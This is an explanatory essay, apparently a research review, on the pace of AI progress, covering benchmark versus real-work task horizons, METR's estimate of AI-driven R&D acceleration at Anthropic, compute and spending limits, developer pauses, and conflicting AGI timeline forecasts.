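Each of these estimates is extrapolated from only two points, and most of the task lengths fall outside the range of those points. They still show how people looking at the same agents can disagree about the pace of progress. Agents now sometimes finish much longer tasks, but the length of task they finish reliably has hardly changed. One possible reason is that many failures on real work have little to do with length. An unclear request or a broken tool can make an agent fail a ten-minute task. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks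 they delegate as the agents improved, so the two sets of figures may cover different work.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most detailed case that tests overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster.

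A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, performance on real work would lag performance on the tests by 15 months at the fastest doubling time above and by 2.7 years at the slowest. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

A smaller test also supports his view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for employees, although two had the highest scores on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

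### AI that speeds up AI research

If better models help build still better ones, progress could be faster than past trends suggest. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 people. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

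The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

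METR also lists reasons why it might have the size of the speed-up wrong. The speed-up could be smaller than estimated, because the index concentrates on tasks that a program can check and because Anthropic's early progress, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. It could also be larger, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated the practical effect of new models.

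METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

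Staff who use Anthropic's best internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These self-reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Code output is also an imperfect measure of research progress. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a large rise in code output implies a smaller rise in research progress, though some of his colleagues disagree.

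Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of progress would require. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to more than double their pace to double the total. Research on algorithms in turn needs both labour and computation for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. If A is the overall acceleration and s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, then

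$$\text{labour speed-up} = \left(1+\frac{A-1}{s}\right)^2$$

If s is one half and A is 2, researchers would have to work as if they were nine times faster. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. But the result is very sensitive to A. METR's own range for A, 1.3 to 3, gives labour speed-ups of 2.6 to 25 times, and the value of 1.4 for all developers gives 3.2 times.

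Cotra then says that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires each improvement in the models to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limited computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A measured doubling shows that AI can speed up research, but not that the speed-up will keep growing.

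The companies' own classifications support the same conclusion. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

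According to the blogger thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI rates High for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is not rated High. The tests include finding out why an experiment failed and reducing the training time of a small language model. These tasks require useful research skills, but they have clear goals. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

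### Limits on compute and money, and pauses

Progress could also slow because it becomes too expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth about $2,400 a day at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. Spending can't grow at that rate for long. Developers have also increased training compute about fourfold per year, which compounds to a 256-fold increase over four years. Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower costs, but growth must eventually slow to what investors and electricity supplies can support.

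Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A two-week pause matters little when the extrapolated dates are 13 months apart. A slowdown by all the leading developers would matter much more, and it can't be predicted by extrapolating a trend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for such a slowdown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the idea, but the US president and the head of Nvidia oppose it.

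### The case for early dates and the case for late ones

Those who expect fast progress have the better record on benchmarks, where most forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were far too low. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that would take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). With a four-month doubling time, the horizon in the extrapolation above would reach one working month in May 2027.

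People who follow the field closely have also underestimated recent progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. A company's target is weaker evidence, because the developer has reasons to sound optimistic and can interpret "researcher" loosely when the target date arrives.

The strongest argument for slower progress is that reinforcement learning has improved exactly the kind of work that tests measure, while most valuable work is different. This is compatible with all of the benchmark gains, and it fits OpenAI's records and the failures on METR's judgement tasks. Ord's work on the cost of longer chains of thought leads him to doubt that recent gains can continue cheaply. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, he said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

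LeCun objects to the method itself, calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Neither critic gives a date, and both positions are compatible with rapid progress on coding and mathematics. Marcus's claim is much easier to defend than LeCun's, because denying that Astra is general doesn't require claiming that its successors never will be.

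The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is the most prominent source of late dates for AGI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

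### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

These forecasts are about different events:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 (median) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 (median) |
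| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

The two Metaculus questions drew similar numbers of forecasters, so the four-year gap between their forecasts probably comes mostly from their definitions. The question with the later forecast also requires physical skill, such as assembling a model car. The institute's definition leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat very good professionals in every other occupation, so one remaining weakness could keep AI from meeting it for years. OpenAI could meet its target in 2028 and the experts' median of 2050 could still be right.

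But definitions can't explain the whole gap. Someone who expects automated research to compound would expect the remaining occupations to be automated within a few years of OpenAI's target. A two-decade gap makes sense only if compounding is weak or the last abilities are much harder to automate than the first.

Public forecasters' medians can also move quickly, as their date for the first AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad did. A Metaculus median is therefore far less certain than its precise month suggests.

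### Which claims deserve the most confidence

Forecasts of next year's score on a checkable test deserve the most confidence, because everyone can agree on what the score means, the result comes soon, and past scores provide a trend. Most of the median forecasts for 2025 were fairly close to the actual results. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, not far above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024.

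A new method can break a trend within months. Using data up to April 2026, researchers gave a median forecast that the time horizon of models reasoning without written steps could exceed seven minutes by 2028. In September, GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Such forecasts need a wide range, especially on the high side, and a test on which models don't already score close to the maximum.

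Forecasts of dependable work on long tasks deserve less confidence. Agents will very likely complete longer tasks next year, since METR's tests and OpenAI's records both show rapid growth in the length of tasks they complete at 50% success. It is much harder to estimate when an employer could hand over a week's work and expect it to be right. The doubling time is uncertain, few people have done the long tasks that set the scale, and the length of tasks agents complete at 80% success may be growing much more slowly in real work than in tests. Forecasters can make such claims easier to grade by stating the success rate, the type of work and who judges the result. Agents could reach 80% success on week-long software tasks with automatic tests years before they reach it on a week of ordinary office work.

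Forecasts that name a year for general human-level reasoning deserve the least confidence. Forecasters disagree about what would count as human-level reasoning, no test covers the whole range of human work, and no earlier cases show how often such forecasts come true. The date also depends on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to work that needs judgement, and on whether faster AI research leads to still faster research. The late 2020s are plausible if both happen, and the 2040s or later are plausible if neither does. The evidence gives no good reason to rule out either period or to single out one year.
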